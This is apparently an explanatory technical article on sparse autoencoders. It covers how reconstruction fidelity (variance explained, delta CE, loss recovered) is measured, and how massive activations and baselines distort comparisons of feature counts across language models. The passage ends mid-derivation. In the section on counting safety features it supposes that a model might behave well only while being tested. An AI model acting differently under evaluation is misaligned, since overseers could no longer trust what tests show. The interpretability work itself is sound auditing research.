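# Matching reconstruction fidelity to compare sparse autoencoder feature counts across language models

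## Sparse autoencoders and why feature counts need a common standard

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into features a person can name. Some features respond to concrete things, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to concepts relevant to safety, such as lying or flattery. The number of features an SAE finds depends heavily on how researchers built it, which makes it hard to compare counts across models. One proposed remedy is to compare only SAEs that reproduce their models' activity equally well.

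A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The standard score for these predictions is the next-token cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), one quarter gives 1.39, and a probability of one gives zero.

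Between input and output, the model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, one running vector per token, called the residual stream, passes through all the layers. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Much of what the model has computed about a token so far should therefore be in that one vector.

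The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret, and so are the model's individual neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

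### How the autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It contains a dictionary of directions, usually with many more entries than the activation vector. Lieberum and colleagues call each dictionary entry a latent and keep the word "feature" for the concept that the language model is thought to represent. The distinction matters because researchers can count only latents.

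The SAE processes one activation vector $x$ at a time. In the baseline design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, the encoder subtracts a learned offset, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights, adds a second offset and sets every negative result to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

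The result $z$ is the sparse code. It holds one number per latent, and for any given token nearly all of them are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its number and adds everything up:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. It is called the unexplained residual, or sometimes dark matter, and is distinct from the residual stream.

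Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small over billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared length of the unexplained residual. The right-hand term penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the code, so activating a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero.

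A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with three entries, $x = (2.1, 2.9, 4.2)$, and an SAE with five latents and offsets of zero. Latent 1 has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and latent 2 the direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder outputs 2 for latent 1, 5 for latent 2 and 0 for the other three. The decoder then computes

$$2 \times (1, 0, 0) + 5 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4)$$

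and leaves an unexplained residual of $(0.1, -0.1, 0.2)$, whose squared length is 0.06. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is $0.01 \times (2 + 5) = 0.07$, and the loss on this token is 0.13. If latent 1 fires on French and latent 2 on legal prose, a researcher would read the activation as "French legal prose", plus a small remainder about which the dictionary is silent.

The number of latents is the SAE's width, written $n$, which is five in the toy case. The average number active on one token is its L0, which is two here. Under the TopK rule, L0 is $k$. Researchers choose the width before training, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explicitly distinguishes it from the unknown number of features in the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a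 production model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

Increasing either the width or the number of active latents makes reconstruction easier. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. With 20 active latents, increasing the width from 16,384 to 131,072 lowered the reconstruction loss from 0.1687 to 0.1553. With a width of 65,536, increasing the number of active latents from 10 to 40 lowered the loss from 0.1819 to 0.1378.

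### Counting safety-relevant features

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, security holes in code and making bioweapons. They warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without being disposed to lie. Counting features is still appealing because it could let an auditor compare models' internals, for example by showing that one model has three times as many deception features as another, or that a round of safety training changed the number of refusal features. Behavioural tests cannot provide such a comparison, and a model might behave well only while being tested.

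The procedure is to train an SAE on each model, label its latents and count the labels. Li and colleagues did a version of this for toxicity on three open models, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each SAE on activations from halfway through each model, with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active per token. For each latent, they collected the ten text spans that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise what the spans had in common or answer "Cannot Tell". GPT-4o-mini then graded each latent's relevance to toxicity as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Two human annotators checked a sample of the latents it had picked out for toxicity and agreed that 84 per cent were relevant.

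Mistral had the most toxicity latents in all three positive grades, and Qwen2 had the fewest in the "Yes" grade. Li and colleagues interpret this ranking as a sign that safety alignment is weak in Mistral and strong in Qwen2. They may be right, but the counts do not establish it. Many of these latents fire on users' requests about burglary or heroin, and a model needs some way of recognising such requests to refuse them, so a high count could just as easily indicate caution. It is also unclear what was counted. Li and colleagues describe the latents both as activated and as "missing", meaning that a reference dataset activates them and a starting dataset does not. If the counts are of missing latents, they also depend on the choice of datasets. Even without these problems, the ranking would mean little unless the three SAEs were about equally good at finding the features in their models.

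### Why the raw tally misleads

The best-known problem is feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on the same one-layer model and looked for latents specific to base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. They found one at a width of 512 and three at 4,096, of which one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encoded ordinary text. They found many more at 16,384.

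A wider SAE finds some new features, but it also describes some old ones more finely, so a higher feature count mixes the two. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents one at a time from a wider SAE into a narrower one trained on the same activations. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they added information that the narrow SAE had missed altogether. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there. The paper illustrates finer description with shapes that come in three colours and three forms. A narrow SAE can cover them with six latents, one per colour and one per form. A wide one may use nine, one per combination, which raises the count by half without capturing anything new. It does so because "blue square" then takes one active latent instead of two, which reduces the sparsity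 penalty.

Dictionary width can change which of two models has the higher feature count. Suppose Model A represents four deception-related concepts, each occurring in many settings, while Model B represents ten, each occurring in a narrow range of settings. A narrow dictionary has one latent per concept, giving counts of 4 for A and 10 for B. In a wide dictionary, each of A's concepts splits into six latents and each of B's into two, giving counts of 24 and 20.

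| Width of the SAE | Deception latents, Model A | Deception latents, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 | 10 |
| 131,072 | 24 | 20 |

B appears to contain more deception than A at the smaller width, but less at the larger width. If two laboratories each chose their own width, the result could range from 4 features in A and 20 in B to 24 in A and 10 in B. Using a common width narrows that range but doesn't settle which model has more, since each row of the table already uses a common width and the two rows rank the models differently.

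It is unclear whether splitting eventually stops at a count that could be treated as the true one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features, but later work gives this mixed support. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They counted features in small networks trained on an artificial puzzle, giving more weight to latents with more total activation. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak one it kept rising at every width they tried. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites an older theoretical result that, in the limit of very wide dictionaries, one optimal solution assigns a separate entry to every data point,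 so counting entries would measure the size of the dataset.

Dead latents also distort the comparison. A latent is dead if it never activates over a large sample, commonly 10 million tokens. Nobody can label it, so it doesn't add to the feature count, and the SAE is effectively narrower than its stated width. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Much of this depends on technique. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent dead latents without countermeasures, but 7 per cent in a 16-million-latent SAE with them.

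Feature counts also depend on how well the SAE is trained. Bricken and colleagues judged that more training data made features sharper and easier to interpret, so an SAE that stops training early is likely to yield fewer latents that can be labeled confidently. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. A difference of a few latents between two models may therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs on the same model.

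### Equal fidelity first, then the count

Bereska and colleagues accept that absolute counts depend on the SAE's settings but hold that relative differences stay meaningful as long as every network gets the same settings. That is a reasonable working rule for networks of similar size and kind, but it is harder to defend across language models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32 active latents, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. Identical settings would therefore give the larger model a worse SAE, and finding fewer deception latents in that model might only mean that its SAE had missed more.

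The alternative is to match the SAEs on reconstruction fidelity and let their settings vary. Researchers train several SAEs on each model, choose one per model that reaches an agreed level of fidelity, and then label and count its features. They commonly measure fidelity in two ways. The fraction of variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures. The increase in prediction loss, or delta CE, measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

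A fidelity score is an appealing standard because it gives some indication of how much of the model's activity the dictionary has covered, which width does not. But Gao and colleagues caution that comparing reconstruction error across widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily. If Model B needs a dictionary eight times as wide as Model A's to reach the agreed score, B's dictionary also has eight times as many places for split features to fill.

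## Fraction of variance explained, and what dominates it

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the SAE's error with the error of a very crude reconstruction, one that ignores the token and always outputs the average activation $\bar{x}$. It is easiest to define through its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1-\mathrm{FVU}$$

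Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. An SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly has an FVE of 1, and one that does only as well as always predicting the average activation has an FVE of 0. If it does worse, FVE is negative and FVU exceeds 1.

Dividing the squared error by the variance makes FVU look comparable across models. Lieberum and colleagues note that the length (norm) of raw activation vectors varies over several orders of magnitude between parts of a network, so a squared error of 50 could be negligible in one part and severe in another. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a hundred, so FVU stays the same. Large SAE releases commonly report FVU. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small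 open model from Alibaba.

Dividing by the total variance corrects for how large the activations are, but not for how the variance is spread across directions, which differs greatly between models.

### One direction can decide the score

Take any set of perpendicular unit directions that spans the activation space. By Pythagoras, the squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared components along those directions, so both halves of the FVU fraction split into one term per direction. Rearranging gives

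$$\mathrm{FVU} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{FVU}_i$$

where $w_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total variance and $\mathrm{FVU}_i$ is the unexplained fraction along that direction alone. The shares add up to one, so FVU is a weighted average, and the weight is variance. Principal component analysis picks the directions so that the first, PC1, has the largest possible variance. If 2,000 directions varied equally, each would count for a twentieth of a per cent of the score. In the middle layers of many language models, PC1 alone counts for more than 90 per cent.

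The cause is that a few numbers in a model's activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, these numbers occur in two fixed coordinates of the activation vector, on the starting token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely constant whatever the input. Sun and colleagues found that they act as bias terms the model needs, and that attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, concentrates on the tokens that have them.

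These values add a great deal of variance because they are present on only a few tokens; a value that was the same on every token would add none. Suppose ordinary activations have a variance of 100, and one token in a hundred carries an extra component of length 1,000 that always points the same way. That component adds a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$, or 99 per cent of the total. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* for raw squared length, without subtracting the average. If the first token's activation has squared length $M$ and the activations of all the other tokens together have $R$, one direction must account for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length. In the six models they plot, the length of the first token's activation jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically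 within the first few layers.

### How much error a high score can hide

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this affects FVE. They used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text to train SAEs on ten open models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each was a TopK SAE with 64 active latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, and had four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, ranged from 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

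Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content variance, and content FVU is the usual ratio after removing PC1 from both the error and the activation. With only two groups of directions, the weighted average becomes

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Training minimises squared error, which has the same weighting, so the SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. Error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

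$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

The approximation held to within 0.2 per cent in the nine models for which they report it. These are their figures on 200,000 held-out tokens:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
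| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |

Qwen's SAE has the best total FVU of the nine, with 99.96 per cent of the variance explained, but the worst content FVU. Gemma-2-9B's SAE has the worst total FVU and ranks in the middle on content FVU. Total FVU differs by a factor of 180 between these two models, while content FVU varies by only a factor of three across the whole table.

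This can badly distort a matched comparison, because two SAEs with the same total FVU can miss very different shares of the content. Suppose researchers choose an SAE for each of two models so that both have a total FVU of 0.02, or 98 per cent of variance explained. In a model with $w_1 = 0.70$, the share of content left unexplained is $0.02/0.30$, or 6.7 per cent. In a model with $w_1 = 0.96$, it is $0.02/0.04$, or 50 per cent, which is about seven times as much.

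An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and output the average for everything else would have an FVE of $w_1$. If the standard were 93.3 per cent, the FVE of Gemma-2-9B's SAE, an SAE that captured only PC1 would meet it in five of the other eight models.

This argument depends on PC1 being something that a feature count can ignore. Delisle and Tan's interventions mostly support that, though not equally in every model. Fixing the PC1 component at its average raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats, so the model depends on that direction. Fixing it at the average for each token position left the loss almost unchanged in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so PC1 seems to carry little beyond position in those two models. In Qwen the loss still rose to 4.44 nats, so PC1 there varies with more than position.

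The 33 per cent for Qwen comes from an SAE with a small dictionary of 14,336 latents, so it is weak evidence of what the best possible SAE for that model could do. It also doesn't mean that the SAE learned nothing beyond PC1. In a separate evaluation, Delisle and Tan found that the SAE left 32 per cent of Qwen's content unexplained, while a reconstruction from the next 64 principal components left 59 per cent unexplained.

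Vision models provide a cleaner test, because some come in two versions that differ mainly in whether they have massive activations. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, stores outsized values on background patches. A variant has extra "register" tokens that take over this role. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 96 per cent of the variance in the ordinary version and 4 per cent in the one with registers. With registers, FVE fell from 98.7 to 57 per cent, while content FVU rose only from 34 to 44 per cent. Most of the apparent drop in quality therefore came from losing a direction that was easy to reconstruct. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry between tokens. In all twelve vision encoders it lists, its SAEs had a lower FVU on high-norm outlier tokens than on all tokens, for example 0.001 against 0.039 in the base-sized DINOv2.

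### SAEs that developers have released

Researchers comparing models will often start from published SAEs, so Delisle and Tan also measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU in several public collections. A ratio of 1 would mean that PC1 does not lower total FVU below content FVU.

The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAE collection for the Gemma 3 models, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. The ratio also varied by layer in the original Gemma Scope, from about 1.04 at layers 9 and 35 of Gemma-2-9B to 1.56 at layer 21, in the middle of the network, where massive activations are strongest.

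Qwen Scope was the outlier, at 98.8. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, one of its SAEs had a total FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average, and a content FVU of 178. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report that accompanies the release, explains that the developers removed activations with extremely large norms before training, most of them from first tokens. Delisle and Tan did not filter their test data, so it included kinds of activations that the SAEs had not been trained on. When Delisle and Tan excluded activations above five times the median norm, about 0.8 per cent of the total, the same SAE had a total FVU of 0.240 and a content FVU of 0.247.

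So the same dictionary can look useless or respectable depending on fewer than one token in a hundred.

### Conventions that change the score

Many researchers leave out the first token because massive activations usually occur there. Lieberum and colleagues exclude beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. Leaving out the first token greatly reduces PC1's share of the variance in some models and barely changes it in others. When Delisle and Tan dropped the first position and recomputed PC1, its share fell from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2, but only from 96 to 92 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, and it stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 77 to 67 per cent, and to 15 per cent when they also dropped the remaining special tokens.

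Filtering by norm catches outliers wherever they occur, but the result depends on the cutoff, which *Qwen-Scope* does not state. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, one SAE had a total FVU of 0.28 with a cutoff of ten times the median norm, and 0.07 with a cutoff of twenty times, which removed no tokens. The stricter filter raised the FVU because it removed the outlier tokens that had made the reconstruction look better.

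Even the length of the text excerpts has an effect, since short excerpts contain proportionally more first tokens. Delisle and Tan tested a single public SAE for Pythia-160M on excerpts of different lengths:

| Excerpt length in tokens | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

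FVE drops from 97.6 to 88.1 per cent as the excerpts get longer, although the SAE is the same and its content FVU is slightly better on the longer excerpts. Delisle and Tan's SAEs used excerpts of at most 128 tokens, which probably puts their $w_1$ values at the high end of what researchers would see in practice.

**The units of the error.** Gao and colleagues subtract the mean across each vector's coordinates and scale every vector to length one before they compute the error, so a token with an enormous norm counts no more than any other. For one of their GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found a content-to-total ratio of 10.9 in the original units and 1.03 in the normalized ones. Lieberum and colleagues also normalize during training, but divide all activations by one fixed number, which doesn't change FVU.

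There is a good case for scaling each token separately. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out that downstream layers rescale the residual stream before using it, which discards its overall length. It also gives an example of how raw units can conceal poor reconstruction. A standard SAE had about the same overall FVE as one that matches activations to latents by angle instead of by length. But on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard SAE's FVE was strongly negative when measured against the variance within that quarter. The overall FVE hid this because its denominator, the global variance, was much larger.

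**The denominator.** Some calculations divide the squared error by the average squared norm, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, instead of by the variance. The two differ by the squared length of the average activation:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\bar{x}\rVert_2^2$$

If the two terms on the right are equal, dividing by the squared norm halves the unexplained fraction for the same SAE. The further a model's average activation is from zero, the better this version makes the SAE look.

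The numerator also varies between papers. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance using the variance of the error, $x - \hat{x}$, instead of the usual mean squared error. An SAE whose reconstruction was wrong by the same vector on every token would get a perfect score under that definition.

A matched comparison therefore needs the same text, excerpt length, token exclusion rule (including its cutoff), units and formula for every model. Training preprocessing can differ if researchers undo it before measuring the error and don't test an SAE on kinds of tokens excluded from its training. A fixed scaling factor can also differ. Even so, the same rule can affect models differently. Dropping the first token almost entirely removes the dominant direction from Llama but leaves it in place in Qwen, so total FVE tells readers little about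 the two models unless $w_1$ is reported with it.

A dominant direction may also explain why changing the number of active latents had only a limited effect on FVE in the Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues, even though more active latents generally improved the model's predictions. If most of the variance lies along a direction that even the sparser SAEs reconstruct well, better reconstruction of other directions would barely raise FVE. *Qwen-Scope* reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was one of the two models where extreme norms appeared most often, which makes this explanation plausible but does not test it directly.

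### Three repairs and their costs

The easiest fix is to match models on content FVU. This works on existing SAEs without retraining and needs only an estimate of PC1, which Delisle and Tan computed from 50,000 activations. Removing PC1 does not leave another dominant direction in its place, at least in the middle of Pythia-160M. At layer 6, PC1 accounts for 92 per cent of the variance and PC2 for 0.7 per cent.

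A few tokens can still dominate content FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan classed 1.9 per cent of tokens as having large norms, and the average squared error outside PC1 was 18 times as high on those tokens as on ordinary ones, so those tokens produce about a quarter of the content error. The content FVU of 178 for the unfiltered Qwen Scope SAE is an extreme case of this.

Bypassing PC1 changes the SAE itself. Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each centred activation, train the SAE to reconstruct what remains, and add the component back before the language model continues. The SAE no longer has to represent PC1, which can free many latents. On massive-activation tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. Bypass lowered content FVU by 33.9 per cent in Qwen, from 33.0 to 21.8 per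 cent, but by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other eight models. It also made the most influential latents much more reproducible between training runs.

Bypass requires a new training run and one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan cut the SAE to 63 active latents to compensate, 99 per cent of the gain remained in Qwen and 68 to 80 per cent in three other models. The resulting latents were not always easier to interpret. In a test of whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when that latent fires, scores for the most important latents rose in five models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Because bypass restores PC1 perfectly, total FVE remains as misleading as before, so researchers who use bypass still have to match on content FVU.

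Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all components have the same variance before training. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in 40 configurations. Measured after the reconstructions were converted back to the original units, explained variance fell by about 5 per cent, from 0.837 to 0.794 for the TopK SAEs, and a score based on prediction loss fell by 2 to 3 per cent. But individual latents became about 7 per cent more accurate at identifying known concepts. Choosing between the two kinds of SAE by total FVE would therefore have favoured the one with the less useful latents.

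Delisle and Tan compared these methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, along with two of the conventions above, which they applied during training. They used a smaller test set, so the standard SAE's figures differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Training method | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.040% | 32.3% |
| Bypass, with 63 latents plus PC1 | 0.025% | 20.2% |
| Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% |
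| Normalizing each token | 0.059% | 47.4% |
| Removing extreme norms from training | 31.5% | 25,329% |

Whitening and bypass reduce content error by similar amounts, but whitening more than doubles the total error. In the other three models that Delisle and Tan tested, whitening changed content FVU by less than 2 per cent in either direction. Normalizing each token worked well for scoring OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but it increased content error by about half when they used it to train on Qwen. Removing tokens with extreme norms from training also gave a higher content FVU on the remaining tokens, 34 per cent against 28 per cent for the standard SAE.

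Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that some of the directions whitening amplifies may be noise, in which case the SAE uses part of its capacity to reconstruct noise. They suggest training the SAE on the language model's prediction loss instead of reconstruction error, so that an error matters only to the extent that it changes the model's output.

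## Increase in prediction loss, and the baselines it depends on

Researchers can also use prediction loss to score a trained SAE, by measuring how much the loss rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. This test weights each direction by how much the later layers depend on it, whereas FVE weights each direction by its variance.

Replacing the activations in this way is called splicing. At a single layer it works like this:

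1. The model processes a passage as usual up to the chosen layer, which gives an activation $x$ for every token.
2. The SAE encodes each $x$ and decodes it into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Each $\hat{x}$ overwrites its $x$ in the residual stream, which discards the unexplained residual.
4. The remaining layers run on the reconstructions and output probabilities for the next token.
5. Researchers compute the loss and compare it with the loss of the intact model on the same passage.

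All the model's information about the passage at that point therefore has to pass through the few latents active on each token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) runs this test on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, none of which supplied activations for training.

### Delta CE and KL divergence

The simplest score is the rise in loss:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{intact}}$$

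It depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it misses any change in how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole distribution. If the intact model gives each token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the spliced model gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

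and researchers average this over positions in the text. Suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the spliced model gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first token is the correct one. Delta CE is zero. KL is $0.3\ln 3 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{3}$, or 0.22 nats.

KL has the opposite weakness. It is positive whenever the predictions change, even if the change corrects a mistake, so it doesn't show whether they got better or worse.

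If text followed the intact model's probabilities, token $v$ would occur with probability $P(v)$, and delta CE, the expected value of $\ln P(v) - \ln Q(v)$, would equal the KL. Delta CE and KL can therefore differ systematically only where real text departs from the intact model's predictions. Both are averages over tokens, so a rare context has little effect on either.

### Loss recovered and its denominator

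A delta CE of 0.2 nats is hard to judge in isolation, so many papers rescale it. They run the model a third time with the activations at the chosen layer set to zero, which is called zero ablation, and report

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) both define the score this way.

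Loss recovered can be high even when the SAE substantially worsens predictions, because the denominator is large. For example, if a model has a loss of 2 nats when intact, 3 with the SAE spliced in and 13 under zero ablation, loss recovered is $(13-3)/(13-2)$, or 91 per cent. Yet the rise of one nat means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5 to 5 per cent.

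Zeroing the residual stream is a very weak baseline because it disrupts later layers as well as removing information. Guessing uniformly among 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen's vocabulary, would give a loss of 11.9 nats. Mendoza-Smith measured higher losses under zero-ablation in Qwen2.5-3B, at 15.98 nats for layer 12 and 23.30 for layer 24. Later layers receive an input unlike any they had in training, and the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Any reconstruction that avoids this disruption gets most of the possible score against this baseline.

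The denominator also varies between models and layers. The right-hand column below is the delta CE that follows from the losses and scores in Mendoza-Smith's paper, for standard SAEs with 64 active latents:

| Model and layer | Intact loss | Zero-ablation loss | Loss recovered | Delta CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 3.44 | 8.93 | 93.8% | 0.34 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3.44 | 12.73 | 94.7% | 0.49 |
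| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 2.96 | 11.96 | 94.6% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 2.29 | 15.98 | 94.5% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 2.29 | 23.30 | 94.6% | 1.13 |

The scores in the bottom four rows are close enough that they would count as matched, although the increase in loss in the last row is more than twice that in the second. In Pythia-70M, the layer with the lower score had the smaller increase in loss. These SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, and the two Qwen dictionaries had just 816 latents, so the increases are larger than a good SAE would cause, but the denominator's effect on the score doesn't depend on the quality of the SAE.

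The rescaling doesn't change the ranking of SAEs trained on one model at one layer, but it brings their scores closer together. In one set of runs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ten times as much training data raised loss recovered only from 97.2 to 97.7 per cent. With a denominator of 11 nats, that gain would be a 0.055-nat reduction in loss.

Scores can also fall below zero. Mendoza-Smith's standard SAE scored −55 per cent at layer 5 of Pythia-70M, the last layer, so the model predicted worse with the SAE's reconstructions than with zeros in place of the activations.

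Mean ablation is a more sensible baseline. It replaces every activation with the average one, which removes what is specific to each token but keeps what all tokens share. Like FVE, loss recovered is then zero when the reconstruction is always the mean. If mean ablation gave a loss of 8 nats in the example above, loss recovered would be $(8-3)/(8-2)$, or 83 per cent.

Mean ablation doesn't fully solve the problem across models, though. Averaging also removes massive activations, which some models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, depend on far more than others. Such a model would have a large denominator under mean ablation too, for reasons that have little to do with how many features its SAE captured. Researchers also have to say which text and token positions they averaged over.

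### Converting a rise in loss into compute

In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to zero ablation. They put little weight on that figure and proposed what they considered a more natural measure, the pretraining compute needed to train a model to the same loss. The spliced model's loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

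The conversion relies on a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute $C$:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable, and $A$ and $a$ are fitted constants. If splicing raises a model's loss from $L$ to $L + \Delta L$, the equivalent compute $C'$ is the amount that would have given the higher loss in the first place:

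$$E + A\,C'^{-a} = L + \Delta L$$

Subtracting $E$ and dividing by $L - E = A\,C^{-a}$ removes $A$:

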